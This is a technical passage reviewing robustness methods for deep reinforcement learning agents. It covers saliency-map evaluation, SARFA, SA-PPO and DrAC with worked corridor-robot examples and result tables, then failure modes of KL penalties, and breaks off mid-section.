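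The hint-pixel test is good evidence that the score can detect a strong cue in a known place. The same paper also uses maps to explain whole strategies, but the test does not check those explanations. In Pong, for example, the map showed the agent attending to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached, and the paper concludes that the agent had learned to exploit a predictable opponent.

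### Separating the chosen action from the rest

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, argue that a saliency map should explain one particular action, whereas Greydanus's score combines the changes to all actions. In one of their chess examples, the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. Removing White's own queen lowers the value of every move by about the same amount, so the queen does not explain why Stockfish chose this one. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive but does not affect the value of the chosen move. Earlier methods marked both pieces as important.

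Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), works in four steps:

1. Convert the agent's Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, and let Δp be the drop in the chosen action's probability after the edit.
2. Leave out the chosen action and rescale the other probabilities to sum to 1. Call the result P_rem.
3. Compute K = 1/(1 + D_KL(P_rem(·|ŝ) || P_rem(·|s))), which is 1 if the other actions keep their proportions and approaches 0 as they change.
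4. Take the harmonic mean of the two, S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

A large KL among the other actions therefore lowers the score. This is the opposite of its role in the perturbation KL.

Suppose the corridor robot reaches a junction, where it drives straight on with probability 0.50, turns left with 0.45 and turns right with 0.05. Driving straight on is the action to explain. The table compares three edits to the image.

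| Straight, left, right after the edit | Perturbation KL | Δp | KL between the turns | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.05, 0.45) | 0.879 | 0 | 1.758 | 0 |
| (0.10, 0.81, 0.09) | 0.511 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.571 |
| (0.10, 0.09, 0.81) | 1.390 | 0.40 | 1.758 | 0.380 |

In the top row, the KL is large although the probability of driving on is unchanged. The edit might have reversed an arrow that tells the robot which way to turn if it turns. In the middle row, the KL is smaller, but the robot now rarely drives on.

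The perturbation KL is exactly the sum of two parts. Let p and q be the chosen action's probabilities before and after the edit. Then

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)) + (1−p) D_KL(P_rem(·|s) || P_rem(·|ŝ))

The first two terms measure the change in the chosen action's probability, and the last measures the change in the relative probabilities of the other actions. In the bottom row, the first two sum to 0.511 nats and the last is 0.879 nats. The perturbation KL adds the change among the other actions to its total, while SARFA lowers the feature's score for it. SARFA also computes that change with the KL in the opposite direction, which makes no difference in this example.

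SARFA is better suited to explaining why the robot drove on than to measuring robustness, because a robot that samples its actions turns half the time in the top row, and the edit sends most of those turns the wrong way. SARFA also scores the bottom row below the middle one, although the bottom row's edit may be more dangerous because it consistently sends the robot to the right. An evaluator can avoid choosing between the two measures by reporting the two parts of the KL separately.

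Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players. The players solved 72% with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map and 41% with maps made by Greydanus's method. SARFA's maps pointed them to useful pieces. But the experiment doesn't test whether the maps match how the program chose its moves, because a map can help people solve a puzzle even if it doesn't.

### Checking the maps by changing the game

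Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Only three of these claims came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three claims themselves using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games. Toybox lets a researcher set the game's state directly and draws the frame from that state, so every edited frame is one the game could produce.

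In Breakout, a player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through it. The tunnel is bright on saliency maps, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways and mirrored the scene, and found that the brightness depended on location and did not follow the tunnel. The agent may still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them, but the claim that it aims at tunnels wherever they appear fails.

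In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright in the saliency maps as the player's character. Resetting, randomising or freezing the score, or making it count down, reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, often because the agent died early, but the maps hardly changed. They correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but not how it did so or which changes would reduce the reward most.

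The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become brighter on the map as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, brightness had little relation to distance. Two of the five enemies showed a weak but statistically clear correlation, in opposite directions. When the researchers moved the enemies, they found no clear effect on brightness for any of the five. All three tests used a single type of agent, so they show that reading a map can mislead, but not how often.

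### Later tests of saliency

The studies by Greydanus, Puri and Atrey and their colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, but later tests support much of the criticism. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on four Atari agents, using 1,000 states from each game. One test replaced the network's weights with random values, starting with the output layer. A faithful saliency map should change a lot, because that layer determines the action, but maps made with Greydanus's score changed comparatively little. Scoring only the chosen action largely fixed this, while replacing the blur with black patches did not.

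Their other test starts from a fully masked frame and uncovers about 1.2% of the pixels at a time, in the order given by the map. If the map is right, the agent's preference for its original action should recover quickly. With a black mask, SARFA recovered this preference best in three of the four games. In Pac-Man it scored 1.70, against 0.06 for a random map. With a mask of random pixels, SARFA scored below the random map in all four games.

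Switching SARFA's own edit to a blur gave it the best results of any method in Pac-Man and Frostbite when tested with random pixels, but its results with black pixels fell to about the level of random maps. A saliency map therefore shows which regions matter under one kind of edit, and the same limit applies to a perturbation KL.

Newer methods learn the saliency map instead of using a fixed formula. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a network, VisionMask, to produce a map for each action, and compares it with five other methods in six environments. Even so, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the use of saliency maps in reinforcement learning as still mainly exploratory, and proposes more systematic measurements.

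Even an accurate map may not be enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes Pong agents whose maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would also watch. But the agents use the computer opponent's paddle, which follows the ball, to estimate the ball's height. The researchers edited the game's memory so that the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent, which should make the game no harder. Yet the agents perform worse when the opponent is hidden or its behaviour is changed.

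In one study, researchers tested agents on simplified versions of 17 games, and every type of agent performed worse overall. They also ran a study with 128 people to check that players could cope with such changes, which makes it unlikely that the edited games were simply harder. But this does not show that every drop came from a learned shortcut. A motionless opponent, for example, is also unfamiliar, and a network may react badly to it for that reason alone.

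### Directions that work in any game

Some edits to an observation change an agent's behaviour without matching any visible feature. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* is the 2022 study that found consistent shifts towards one action in JamesBond. It calls a direction in pixel space highly sensitive if a small step along it greatly reduces reward while a random step of the same length does not. The study computes such a direction from one random state, then adds the same small step along it to every frame of another episode.

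The study measures impact on a scale where 0 means no loss of score and 1 means a score as low as always choosing the worst action would give. In six Atari games, Gaussian noise had an impact of at most 0.08. Directions from one state of the same game, found with an attack that favours changing few pixels, had impacts from 0.52 to 1.00. Directions from a different game had impacts from 0.31 to 0.99.

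The study also tried directions from ordinary agents on agents trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues to resist such attacks.

| Resistant agent's game | Gaussian noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| BankHeist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

These figures average only ten episodes each. The study also set the size of the change by checking that Gaussian noise of that size did little harm, not by the limit used in the agents' training. The results therefore do not contradict the guarantees within that limit.

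The study concludes that the games share fragile patterns that agents learn to use. A direction computed in CrazyClimber cannot represent the ball in Pong. In a feature test, repainting a wall changes thousands of pixels at once, and part of that change may lie along a sensitive direction. The KL would then be high even if the policy had learned nothing about walls.

### Edits that break a correlation

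Ding and colleagues designed their changes to target correlations between state variables. They pick one variable in a recorded state and replace its value with the value from another recorded state. The donor is the state with the highest ratio of

(squared difference in the chosen variable) / (squared difference in all the others)

Suppose the current state has a brightness of 0.9 and a traffic density of 0.8. A night-time state (0.1, 0.2) has a ratio of 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. A dusk state (0.5, 0.6) has a ratio of 0.16/0.04, or 4. The rule picks the dusk state and produces (0.5, 0.8), which is heavy traffic at dusk. The swap weakens the link between light and traffic, and both values come from real data.

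A learned model then predicts the next state and the reward, and the policy trains on a mixture of real and altered data. Ding and colleagues tested this on eight driving and robot-arm tasks in which a correlation from training no longer held at test time. They scaled rewards so that an ordinary agent scored 1 before the change. After the change, the ordinary agent scored between 0.08 and 0.81, and their agent scored between 0.61 and 1.04.

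They also tested an agent trained against an adversary that makes small changes to the state. It did worse than the ordinary agent on four tasks and better on the other four, and most differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Training against small changes therefore gave no reliable protection against broken correlations.

The researchers measured reward rather than KL, but an evaluator could use the same swaps to produce altered observations. However, a swap can break a real causal link between variables as well as a spurious one, and the researchers tested the method only on short lists of state variables, not on images.

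### Controls for a feature edit

Suppose darkening the amber lamp in the robot's image gives a KL of 1.76 nats. Four controls help establish whether the lamp is responsible.

The evaluator darkens 99 other patches of the same size by the same amount. If the highest KL among them is 0.05 nats, the robot is reacting to the lamp in particular. If many of them give about 1.5 nats, it is reacting to dark patches in general. Random noise of the same norm is a poor substitute for these edits, because almost any structured edit would give a high KL by comparison.

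To keep the replacement in-distribution, the evaluator pastes in the same region from a real frame in which the lamp is dark, rather than a grey square. Pasting in a lit lamp from another frame is a control for the pasting and should give a KL near zero. The combination of parts may still have to be new, as with the missing key in Key2Door, but each part of the image should resemble training observations.

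A lit lamp casts a glow on the floor, and the robot may respond to the lamp or the glow. The evaluator should measure the KL divergence after changing the lamp alone, the glow alone, and both together. Comparing the three values also reveals backup cues, such as the floor sign that hid the robot's dependence on the lamp in the warehouse.

If a simulator is available, the evaluator can switch off a lamp in the simulated building and render the image again, so that the glow and reflections change with it. Running the policy from there shows whether its response reduces its reward. If there is no simulator, a learned model like the one Ding and colleagues use can stand in, but the model's errors then affect the result. Policies with memory still carry information from before the edit, so it is safer to make the edit at the start of a run.

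## Training with the divergence as a penalty

An evaluator who can measure the perturbation KL can also train the policy to reduce it. At each update, the algorithm computes the KL for the observations it has just collected and adds it to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × E[ D_KL(π(·|s) || π(·|ŝ)) ]

The task loss is the loss the algorithm would minimise without the penalty, and it falls as the expected return rises. E is an average over the collected observations, and the weight λ sets how much return to trade for a more stable action distribution.

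The effect of λ can be worked out exactly in the three-state example from earlier. With probability q, the policy picks the right action for the state it sees, so its average reward per step is q on true observations. The largest KL divergence between its action distributions in two states is (2q − 1) ln(q/(1 − q)). If the task loss is minus the average reward per step, each λ has one best value of q.

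| λ | Best q | KL (nats) | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 100 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.989 | 4.41 | 98.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.865 | 1.36 | 86.5 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.031 | 56.2 | 43.8 |

Here each point gained in worst-case return lowers nominal return by one point. The trade-off can be better in richer environments, because the policy may learn to act in a way that depends less on exact observations.

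### SA-PPO and the worst nearby observation

Zhang and colleagues call their penalised version of PPO state-adversarial PPO, or SA-PPO. It uses a Gaussian policy whose covariance matrix Σ is the same for all observations. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and estimate the advantage of each action, as ordinary PPO does.
2. For each collected observation s, look for the ŝ in B(s) that gives the largest KL.
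3. Take ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) as the penalty for that observation, where μ is the mean action. This is the perturbation KL.
4. Add up the penalties, multiply by λ, add the result to PPO's loss and update the network.

The worst ŝ changes as the network learns, so the algorithm must keep repeating the search. The rest of PPO's loss uses only true observations.

The second step can use either Langevin search or convex relaxation, as described earlier. If Langevin search misses the worst observation, the penalty understates the largest KL. With convex relaxation, training lowers an upper bound on the KL. If that bound is loose, the network is also penalised for changes in its output that no allowed observation could cause.

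Zhang and colleagues tried six values of λ between 0.003 and 1 and kept every other setting at the value that suited ordinary PPO. The table gives average rewards for the agents they trained with Langevin search.

| Attack on the SA-PPO agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,523.1 | 4,911.8 | 6,624.0 |
| KL-maximising | 2,996.6 | 4,755.7 | 6,586.4 |
| Value-guided | 1,403.3 | 2,605.6 | 6,200.5 |
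| Both combined | 1,415.4 | 2,468.4 | 6,073.8 |

Under the strongest of five attacks, training with the penalty raised the return in Humanoid from 884 for ordinary PPO to 6,074, in Walker2d from 914 to 2,468, and in Hopper from 734 to 1,403. The Humanoid agent lost only 8% of its return to the attack, but the Walker2d agent still lost half. With convex relaxation, the returns under attack were somewhat lower, at 4,690 in Humanoid and 2,076 in Walker2d.

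In Walker2d, the KL-maximising attack removed about 3% of the reward from both the ordinary and the penalised agent, so it would not have shown the improvement. The penalty lowered the agent's KL, but the benefit appeared only under an attack that takes value into account.

Each of these figures describes one agent, and PPO's results vary a lot between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents with each method in each environment. The median and both quartiles of the return under attack were higher with the penalty, so the improvement did not come from one lucky run. The penalty also raised the nominal return in Humanoid from 5,271 to 6,624, perhaps by making it easier to learn from observations that contain 376 numbers.

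The penalty has also been adapted to two other algorithms. DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy for continuous actions, receives a penalty on the distance between its actions for s and ŝ. A Q-learning agent receives a penalty if an allowed perturbation brings another action's Q-value close to that of the original greedy action. In the Atari game BankHeist, the penalty raised the Q-learning agent's score under attack from 56 to 1,006, while its score without an attack fell from 1,308 to 1,245.

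A simpler approach is to attack the agent while it collects training experience, without adding a penalty. When Zhang and colleagues trained PPO this way, attacking half of the steps, the Humanoid agent earned a reward of only 234 even without an attack. Wang's Atari agents did learn from perturbed frames, though slowly.

### DrAC and transformed images

Altered observations can also help an agent cope with new surroundings. In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) used image transformations such as cropping and colour changes to do this. They tested their method on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate a new level from each random seed, so an agent can train on some levels and be tested on others.

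RAD, an earlier method, feeds transformed images straight into PPO. This causes a problem because PPO updates the policy several times on the same batch of experience. To correct for changes in the policy since the batch was collected, PPO weights each sampled action by the importance ratio π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s). Before the first update, the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio should be 1.

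Suppose the corridor robot collected its experience on ordinary images, and the algorithm then uses dimmed versions of them in the numerator. The ratios are no longer 1, even though the policy has not changed. PPO clips the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, and ignores a sample if learning from it would push the ratio further outside that range.

| Sampled action | Original image | Dimmed image | Ratio | If better than average | If worse than average |
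|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | Weight 0.67 | Ignored |
| Stop | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.00 | Ignored | Weight 4 |

The robot would learn nothing from a good decision to stop and four times as much as it should from a bad one. Without clipping, the weighted average would still estimate how good the robot's choices would be if it acted on dimmed images. But PPO is supposed to improve the robot's choices on the images it actually receives, and large ratios make the estimate noisy.

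If the numerator and the denominator both use the dimmed image, the ratio starts at 1. The average is still wrong, because the formula requires actions sampled with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and the robot sampled them with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10.

The method of Raileanu and colleagues, data-regularized actor-critic (DrAC), avoids both problems by keeping transformed images out of PPO's objective:

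1. Collect experience and compute PPO's objective using only the original images.
2. Transform each image at random, for example by cropping it at a random position.
3. Compute the KL from the policy's distribution on the original to its distribution on the transformed copy.
4. Compute the squared difference between the critic's values for the two images.
5. Subtract λ times the sum of these two terms from PPO's objective, and update the networks to maximise the result.

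The value of λ was 0.1. During an update, the penalty's gradient flows only through the outputs for the transformed copy, as the next section explains.

SA-PPO searches for the worst alteration, whereas DrAC applies transformations that the designer chooses. These can change most of the pixels, so they would fall far outside SA-PPO's perturbation sets. They have to leave the correct action unchanged, which rules out mirroring the image in tasks where that would swap "left" and "right".

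Raileanu and colleagues trained the agents on 200 levels of each game, with ten random seeds, and scaled the scores so that ordinary PPO's score is 100.

| Training method | Mean, training levels | Mean, test levels | Median, test levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RAD | 109.1 | 131.3 | 114.2 |
| KL term only | 117.7 | 126.6 | 110.8 |
| Value term only | 108.2 | 115.4 | 110.6 |
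| DrAC (both terms) | 119.6 | 138.1 | 118.5 |
| DrAC, random choice of transformation | 99.5 | 103.4 | 102.4 |
| DrAC, automatic choice of transformation | 118.9 | 139.7 | 118.5 |

For each game, RAD and the next three methods in the table used whichever of eight transformations had the best test score, which biases their results upward. The automatic version in the bottom row avoids this because it learns from the training returns which transformation to use.

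The choice of transformation mattered more than the separate term. Picking a transformation at random for each update removed nearly all of DrAC's advantage. RAD, by comparison, came within seven points of DrAC on the test levels, with standard deviations of nine to ten points, and the KL term alone scored slightly below RAD. So a wrong importance ratio does little harm if the transformation is well chosen, probably because the policy's probabilities then change little. But with greyscale images or random convolutions, which pass the image through a randomly weighted filter, RAD did much worse than ordinary PPO in three games. DrAC did at least as well as PPO with the same transformations.

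Raileanu and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of training images with backgrounds from other Procgen games and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two action distributions. The divergence averaged 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for DrAC with automatic choice of transformation. None of the eight transformations swaps backgrounds, so the stability carried over to an alteration that the agents had not trained on. However, some of the transformations change colours, which makes the test less independent of the training.

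### The 2026 evaluation

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues tested SA-PPO's penalty alone and combined with two other methods. These methods also add a term to PPO's loss, but their terms depend on how good each action is.

Radial uses convex relaxation to bound each action's probability under perturbation. It then trains the policy to perform well assuming that each better-than-average action has its lowest probability within these bounds and each worse-than-average action has its highest. WocaR-RL estimates how much each action would be worth if an adversary attacked the agent from then on, and trains the policy to favour actions with high estimates.

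Neither method directly requires the action distribution to stay the same when the observation is altered. WocaR-RL may teach a robot which action is safest in each state, but a perturbed observation can still make it choose a different action. Adding the KL penalty addresses this. Andam and colleagues derive bounds on lost reward that contain both kinds of term.

Three types of attacker were trained against each policy. Robust Sarsa, the value-guided attack described earlier, had 432 configurations. SA-RL and PA-AD, which both train a second agent to produce the perturbations, had 600 and 1,296, for a total of 2,328 attackers per method and environment. Each attacker played 1,000 episodes. The figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the episodes.

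| Environment | Training method | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Penalty alone | 4,903.3 | 3,795.7 | 3,940.0 | 3,796.9 |
| | Radial | 4,053.8 | 4,028.1 | 4,037.2 | 4,033.1 |
| | Radial + penalty | 5,272.0 | 4,613.6 | 4,620.3 | 4,780.0 |
| | WocaR-RL | 5,666.4 | 401.4 | −88.8 | 50.8 |
| | WocaR-RL + penalty | 4,786.4 | 4,396.7 | 4,469.4 | 4,458.2 |
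| Hopper | Penalty alone | 3,555.2 | 1,363.3 | 1,128.5 | 1,140.5 |
| | Radial | 3,487.2 | 858.6 | 888.1 | 937.0 |
| | Radial + penalty | 2,877.0 | 1,056.6 | 1,053.6 | 1,054.3 |
| | WocaR-RL | 3,317.3 | 595.9 | 761.4 | 727.3 |
| | WocaR-RL + penalty | 3,146.6 | 1,150.7 | 1,279.9 | 1,217.7 |
| Walker2d | Penalty alone | 6,129.0 | 802.6 | 400.9 | 591.0 |
| | Radial | 3,114.0 | 543.3 | 792.3 | 824.4 |
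| | Radial + penalty | 4,588.0 | 4,133.6 | 4,117.6 | 3,977.2 |
| | WocaR-RL | 6,402.7 | 184.9 | 257.0 | 284.3 |
| | WocaR-RL + penalty | 4,799.8 | 4,444.1 | 4,470.0 | 4,465.9 |

Adding the penalty improved both Radial and WocaR-RL against every type of attack in all three environments. The largest gain was for WocaR-RL in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where the worst return rose from −89 to 4,397. WocaR-RL's nominal return fell in all three environments, by 16% in HalfCheetah (from 5,666 to 4,786), 5% in Hopper and 25% in Walker2d. Radial's nominal return fell in Hopper but rose in HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

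Training with the penalty alone was unreliable. The worst return was 23% below nominal in HalfCheetah, 68% below in Hopper and 93% below in Walker2d. Radial and WocaR-RL also collapsed in Walker2d when used alone, but each kept most of its return when combined with the penalty.

Part of that gain may come from how Andam and colleagues selected agents. For each method, they trained agents with many settings and kept those with high nominal returns. They then dropped the agents that did badly against 40 robust Sarsa attackers, ran the full evaluation on the rest, and reported the one that did best under attack. Selecting for high nominal returns tends to favour a small λ, so it may have removed agents trained with the penalty alone that were more robust.

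Selecting and scoring an agent with the same attacks also makes the results look better than those of a typical training run. With 1,000 episodes, the evaluation measures each agent fairly precisely, but the table has only one agent per row, so it does not show how much results vary between training runs. The interquartile mean leaves out the worst quarter of episodes, which matters if a single fall could break a real robot.

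Adding the penalty increased training time slightly, from 2.40 to 2.53 hours with Radial and from 2.49 to 2.76 hours with WocaR-RL. The same evaluation includes methods that adjust λ during training, which the next section covers.

### Why the 2020 and 2026 results are not comparable

In Walker2d, policies trained with the penalty alone earned a return of 2,468 under attack in the 2020 study and 401 in the 2026 study. In Hopper, the returns were 1,403 and 1,129. Both studies used two million training steps and the same limits on perturbation size in these environments, but they differed in many other ways.

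Andam and colleagues used stronger attacks in 2026 than Zhang and colleagues had. Zhang and colleagues took each agent's lowest reward across five attacks, none of which trained a second agent to attack. Andam and colleagues included two attacks that did, and tried hundreds of configurations of each. Stronger attacks reveal weaknesses that were already there, so a lower figure doesn't mean the method got worse.

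The agents also differed. Before any attack, the Walker2d agent earned 4,912 in the 2020 study and 6,129 in the 2026 study. The 2020 figure of 2,468 is for a penalty computed with Langevin search. Andam and colleagues compute theirs with convex relaxation, for which the 2020 figure was 2,076. The studies also averaged returns differently, with the 2020 study using the ordinary mean of 50 episodes. Both studies used the robust Sarsa attack, under which the returns were 2,606 in 2020 and 803 in 2026, but the later study tried 432 configurations of it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agents either.

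Measuring how much of the drop came from the attackers would require running the 2026 attackers against the 2020 agents. The 2026 results include no ordinary PPO agent, so they cannot show how much the penalty alone helped against those attackers. The evidence that the penalty helps when used alone comes mainly from the 2020 comparison. The 2026 results support combining it with a term that accounts for value.

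### Performance on unfamiliar levels

DrAC's test scores suggest that a policy with a stable action distribution also performs better in new environments. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about this link in *Representation Convergence*. They model each version of a game as a different rendering of the same underlying states. The agent trains on some renderings and is tested on renderings drawn from the full set.

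R is the largest total variation distance between a policy's action distributions for two renderings of the same state. It is the same kind of measure as the perturbation KL, with all the renderings of a state as the perturbation set. By Pinsker's inequality, R is at most the square root of half the largest KL divergence between those distributions.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the test return when training replaces one policy with another. The bound starts from an estimate of the new policy's training return and subtracts

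- a multiple of the total variation distance between the two policies on the training renderings;
- a multiple of R for the old policy and another for the new one;
- a fixed term, 2r_max(1 − Z)/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest absolute reward and Z is the probability that a rendering drawn for the test is one of the training renderings.

Lowering R therefore improves the guarantee, but it remains weak. If rewards are never negative, the return can't exceed r_max/(1 − γ), and the fixed term alone is at least that large whenever Z is 0.5 or less. When the training levels are a tiny share of all possible levels, as in Procgen, the fixed term is about twice the largest possible return.

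A simpler argument gives a stronger result. If R is zero, the policy acts the same way in every rendering, so its test and training returns must be equal. The earlier bound on lost reward also applies to two renderings, and it shrinks to zero as R does. Both arguments assume that only the appearance changes. Procgen's test levels also have new layouts, so a policy that ignores backgrounds may still fail in a maze it has never seen.

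Xie and colleagues trained two PPO agents together and added a KL term that pulls each agent's action distribution towards the other's on the same observations. They call this mutual distillation. The two agents start from different random networks and collect different experience, so they may pick up different spurious features. Suppose one agent has mostly seen coins on the right when the background is red, and the other has seen them on both sides. Training the first agent to match the second then discourages it from using the background colour.

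This KL compares two policies on the same input, so it is not the perturbation KL. If both agents learn the same spurious feature, they agree perfectly and the penalty does nothing to remove it. This could easily happen because both agents trained on the same 500 levels.

Even so, test scores rose in all the Procgen games. The average BigFish score was 0.26 without the KL term, 9.87 with a weight of 0.1, 16.11 with a weight of 1 and 7.69 with a weight of 10. A single PPO agent with twice the network size, batch size and training steps still scored lower than agents trained as a pair, so the pair's doubled experience does not by itself explain the gain. Xie and colleagues also froze all but the final layer of each trained network and briefly retrained that layer. The network from mutual distillation then scored 22.67 in BigFish and the one from ordinary PPO scored 0.19, so the benefit came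 from the features the network had learned.

They also tried to measure R by passing 100 frames per game through 100 random filters each and recording the largest total variation distance. The reported values are lower with mutual distillation, but several for ordinary PPO are above 10, and total variation distance cannot exceed 1. The numbers must measure something else or contain an error, so the experiments are stronger evidence that mutual distillation improves test scores than that it does so by lowering R.

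The same group's *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the perturbation KL directly. It adds a second limit to each update, alongside the usual trust-region limit on the KL between the old and new policies. The second limit applies to the KL between the new policy's action distributions for two renderings of the same state.

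The second limit is hard to apply because an agent rarely sees the same state in two renderings. The paper therefore uses the different internal representations that two agents form of the same observation. Each agent is trained to use these differences to disrupt the other's policy while keeping its own stable. The paper reports that this method got better test results than PPO in eight Procgen games.

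A network can also generate the second rendering. *Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman and Xue, 2023) presents ARPO, in which a generator network restyles the image to change the agent's action, and the policy is trained to keep its action the same. This resembles SA-PPO's search, but the generator can change the whole look of the image.

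### Removing a known spurious input

If the designer knows which input is spurious, removing it is simpler than penalising the policy's response to it. CausalPPO, described earlier, takes this approach. Altering a removed input gives a KL of zero, even in states that training never reaches. A penalty lowers the KL only for the observations and alterations that occur in training, and it usually leaves some response, because responding to the input can add more reward than penalty.

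Removing a spurious feature works best when it is a separate input. If the corridor robot received the state of the amber lamp as its own number, the designer could delete that number. But when the lamp is part of the camera image, covering it could also hide a crate, and its glow on the floor would still show whether it was lit. A penalty can instead use pairs of images, one with the lamp lit and one with it dark, and a simulator can render the glow to match.

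Removing information from the observations also removes it in the cases where the policy needs it. Suppose the brightness of the image usually doesn't matter, but the robot should stop if the lights fail completely. A policy with no information about brightness could never learn to do this. With a penalty, the designer can include moderate dimming in B(s) and leave out total darkness, so that the robot learns to ignore dimming and can still respond to darkness.

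## How the penalty can fail and what is done about it

### A policy that ignores its observation

If the corridor robot drove on with probability 0.90 whatever its camera showed, the KL penalty would be zero, but the robot would run into crates. Giving the penalty a large weight can therefore interfere with learning the task.

The perturbation set determines how serious the conflict is. If no altered image of a crate could also be an altered image of a clear corridor, a policy can stop for every altered crate image and drive on for every altered clear image, with zero penalty and no loss of reward. If even one image could be an altered version of both, the KL penalty can be zero only if the robot treats the crate and the clear corridor alike.

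Even when the sets are separate, the constant policy is easier to reach. A new network gives almost the same probabilities for every image, so the penalty starts near its minimum. As the robot begins to stop for crates, its output changes gradually from one kind of image to the other, so it also varies within each set. The penalty therefore works against learning from the first useful step.

In the three-state example, the policy picks the right action for the state it sees with probability q. For large λ, the best q is about 0.5 + 1/(16λ), which is 0.506 at λ = 10. The best q approaches 0.5 as λ grows but never reaches it, because a small response to the observation increases the reward in proportion to its size and the KL penalty in proportion to its square. If the penalty uses total variation distance instead, it also grows in proportion to the size of the response, so the best policy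 ignores its observation completely once λ exceeds 0.5.

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, warn that penalties of this kind may limit what a network can express, especially when the perturbations are strong. In their tests on the Atari game Freeway, an ordinary Q-learning agent scored 33.9 without an attack, while one trained with the Q-learning penalty of Zhang and colleagues scored 30.0. The penalised agent still scored 30.0 under small attacks that reduced the ordinary agent's score to zero, so the penalty may still be worthwhile despite the lower score without an attack.

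A falling KL together with a flat return is the usual symptom. To confirm it, an evaluator can measure the KL between observations that call for different actions, such as the same corridor with and without a crate. This KL should stay high. (Some methods train such a KL upwards, which has dangers of its own that the next section covers.)

One remedy is to increase the perturbations gradually. For their fixed-weight methods, Andam and colleagues raised the size limit ε from zero to its full value over the first 75% of training, so the agent could learn much of the task before the penalty reached full strength. If the return still stays flat, λ or the perturbation set is probably too large.

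### Spreading the distribution

A policy can also lower its KL by acting more randomly. Suppose the robot chooses a speed from a Gaussian distribution, and dimming the image shifts the mean by 0.2 metres per second. With a standard deviation of σ = 0.2, the KL is 0.2²/(2 × 0.2²), or 0.5 nats. Doubling σ to 0.4 reduces the KL to 0.125 nats, even though dimming still shifts the mean by the same amount.

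The robot behaves exactly as before if it carries out its mean action, but less steadily if it samples its speed. The standard deviation of the difference between two speeds drawn for the same image has risen from 0.28 to 0.57 metres per second.

This can happen only if σ is trainable and the code does not treat it as a constant inside the penalty. In that case, the derivative of the KL with respect to ln σ is −(Δμ)²/σ², which is minus twice the KL, so the penalty pushes σ up more strongly when the KL is higher. The task loss usually pushes σ down, because more random actions reduce reward, and σ settles where the two balance. SA-PPO's penalty contains the covariance matrix Σ, so anyone who reimplements it has to decide whether gradients should pass through Σ.

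Policies with a finite list of actions can do the same by shrinking their log-odds. The corridor robot drives on with probability 0.90 on the original image and 0.60 on the dimmed one. Halving its log-odds changes these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.55, and the KL falls from 0.226 to 0.085 nats. The greedy action for both images is still to drive on, but the robot now stops at a quarter of its steps in a clear corridor.

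An evaluator can detect this by recording entropy alongside the KL. If entropy rises while the greedy-flip rate or the shift in the mean action stays the same, the policy has become more random without becoming steadier. For continuous actions, the simplest remedy is to penalise the distance between the two mean actions, as Zhang and colleagues did for the deterministic policies of DDPG. A designer who prefers the KL can hold σ constant inside the penalty.

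Evaluating the mean action also prevents a larger σ from hiding the problem. Andam and colleagues report nominal returns for deterministic versions of their final policies, so extra randomness could not have directly affected those figures.

### Which distribution stays fixed

The penalty compares two outputs of the same network, and training could reduce it by changing either one. In the corridor example, the magnitude of the penalty's gradient with respect to the log-odds of driving on is 0.30 for the dimmed image and 0.16 for the original. Without a stop-gradient, training would raise the robot's confidence on the dimmed image but also lower it on the original, where the robot was already acting well.

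DrAC treats the distribution on the original image as a fixed target, so the penalty does not push it directly towards the distribution on the altered image. The penalty can still change it indirectly, because both distributions come from the same weights.

The designer still has to choose the direction of the KL. Let sg[·] mark the fixed distribution and let H be the entropy. With the target first, which is the order of the perturbation KL,

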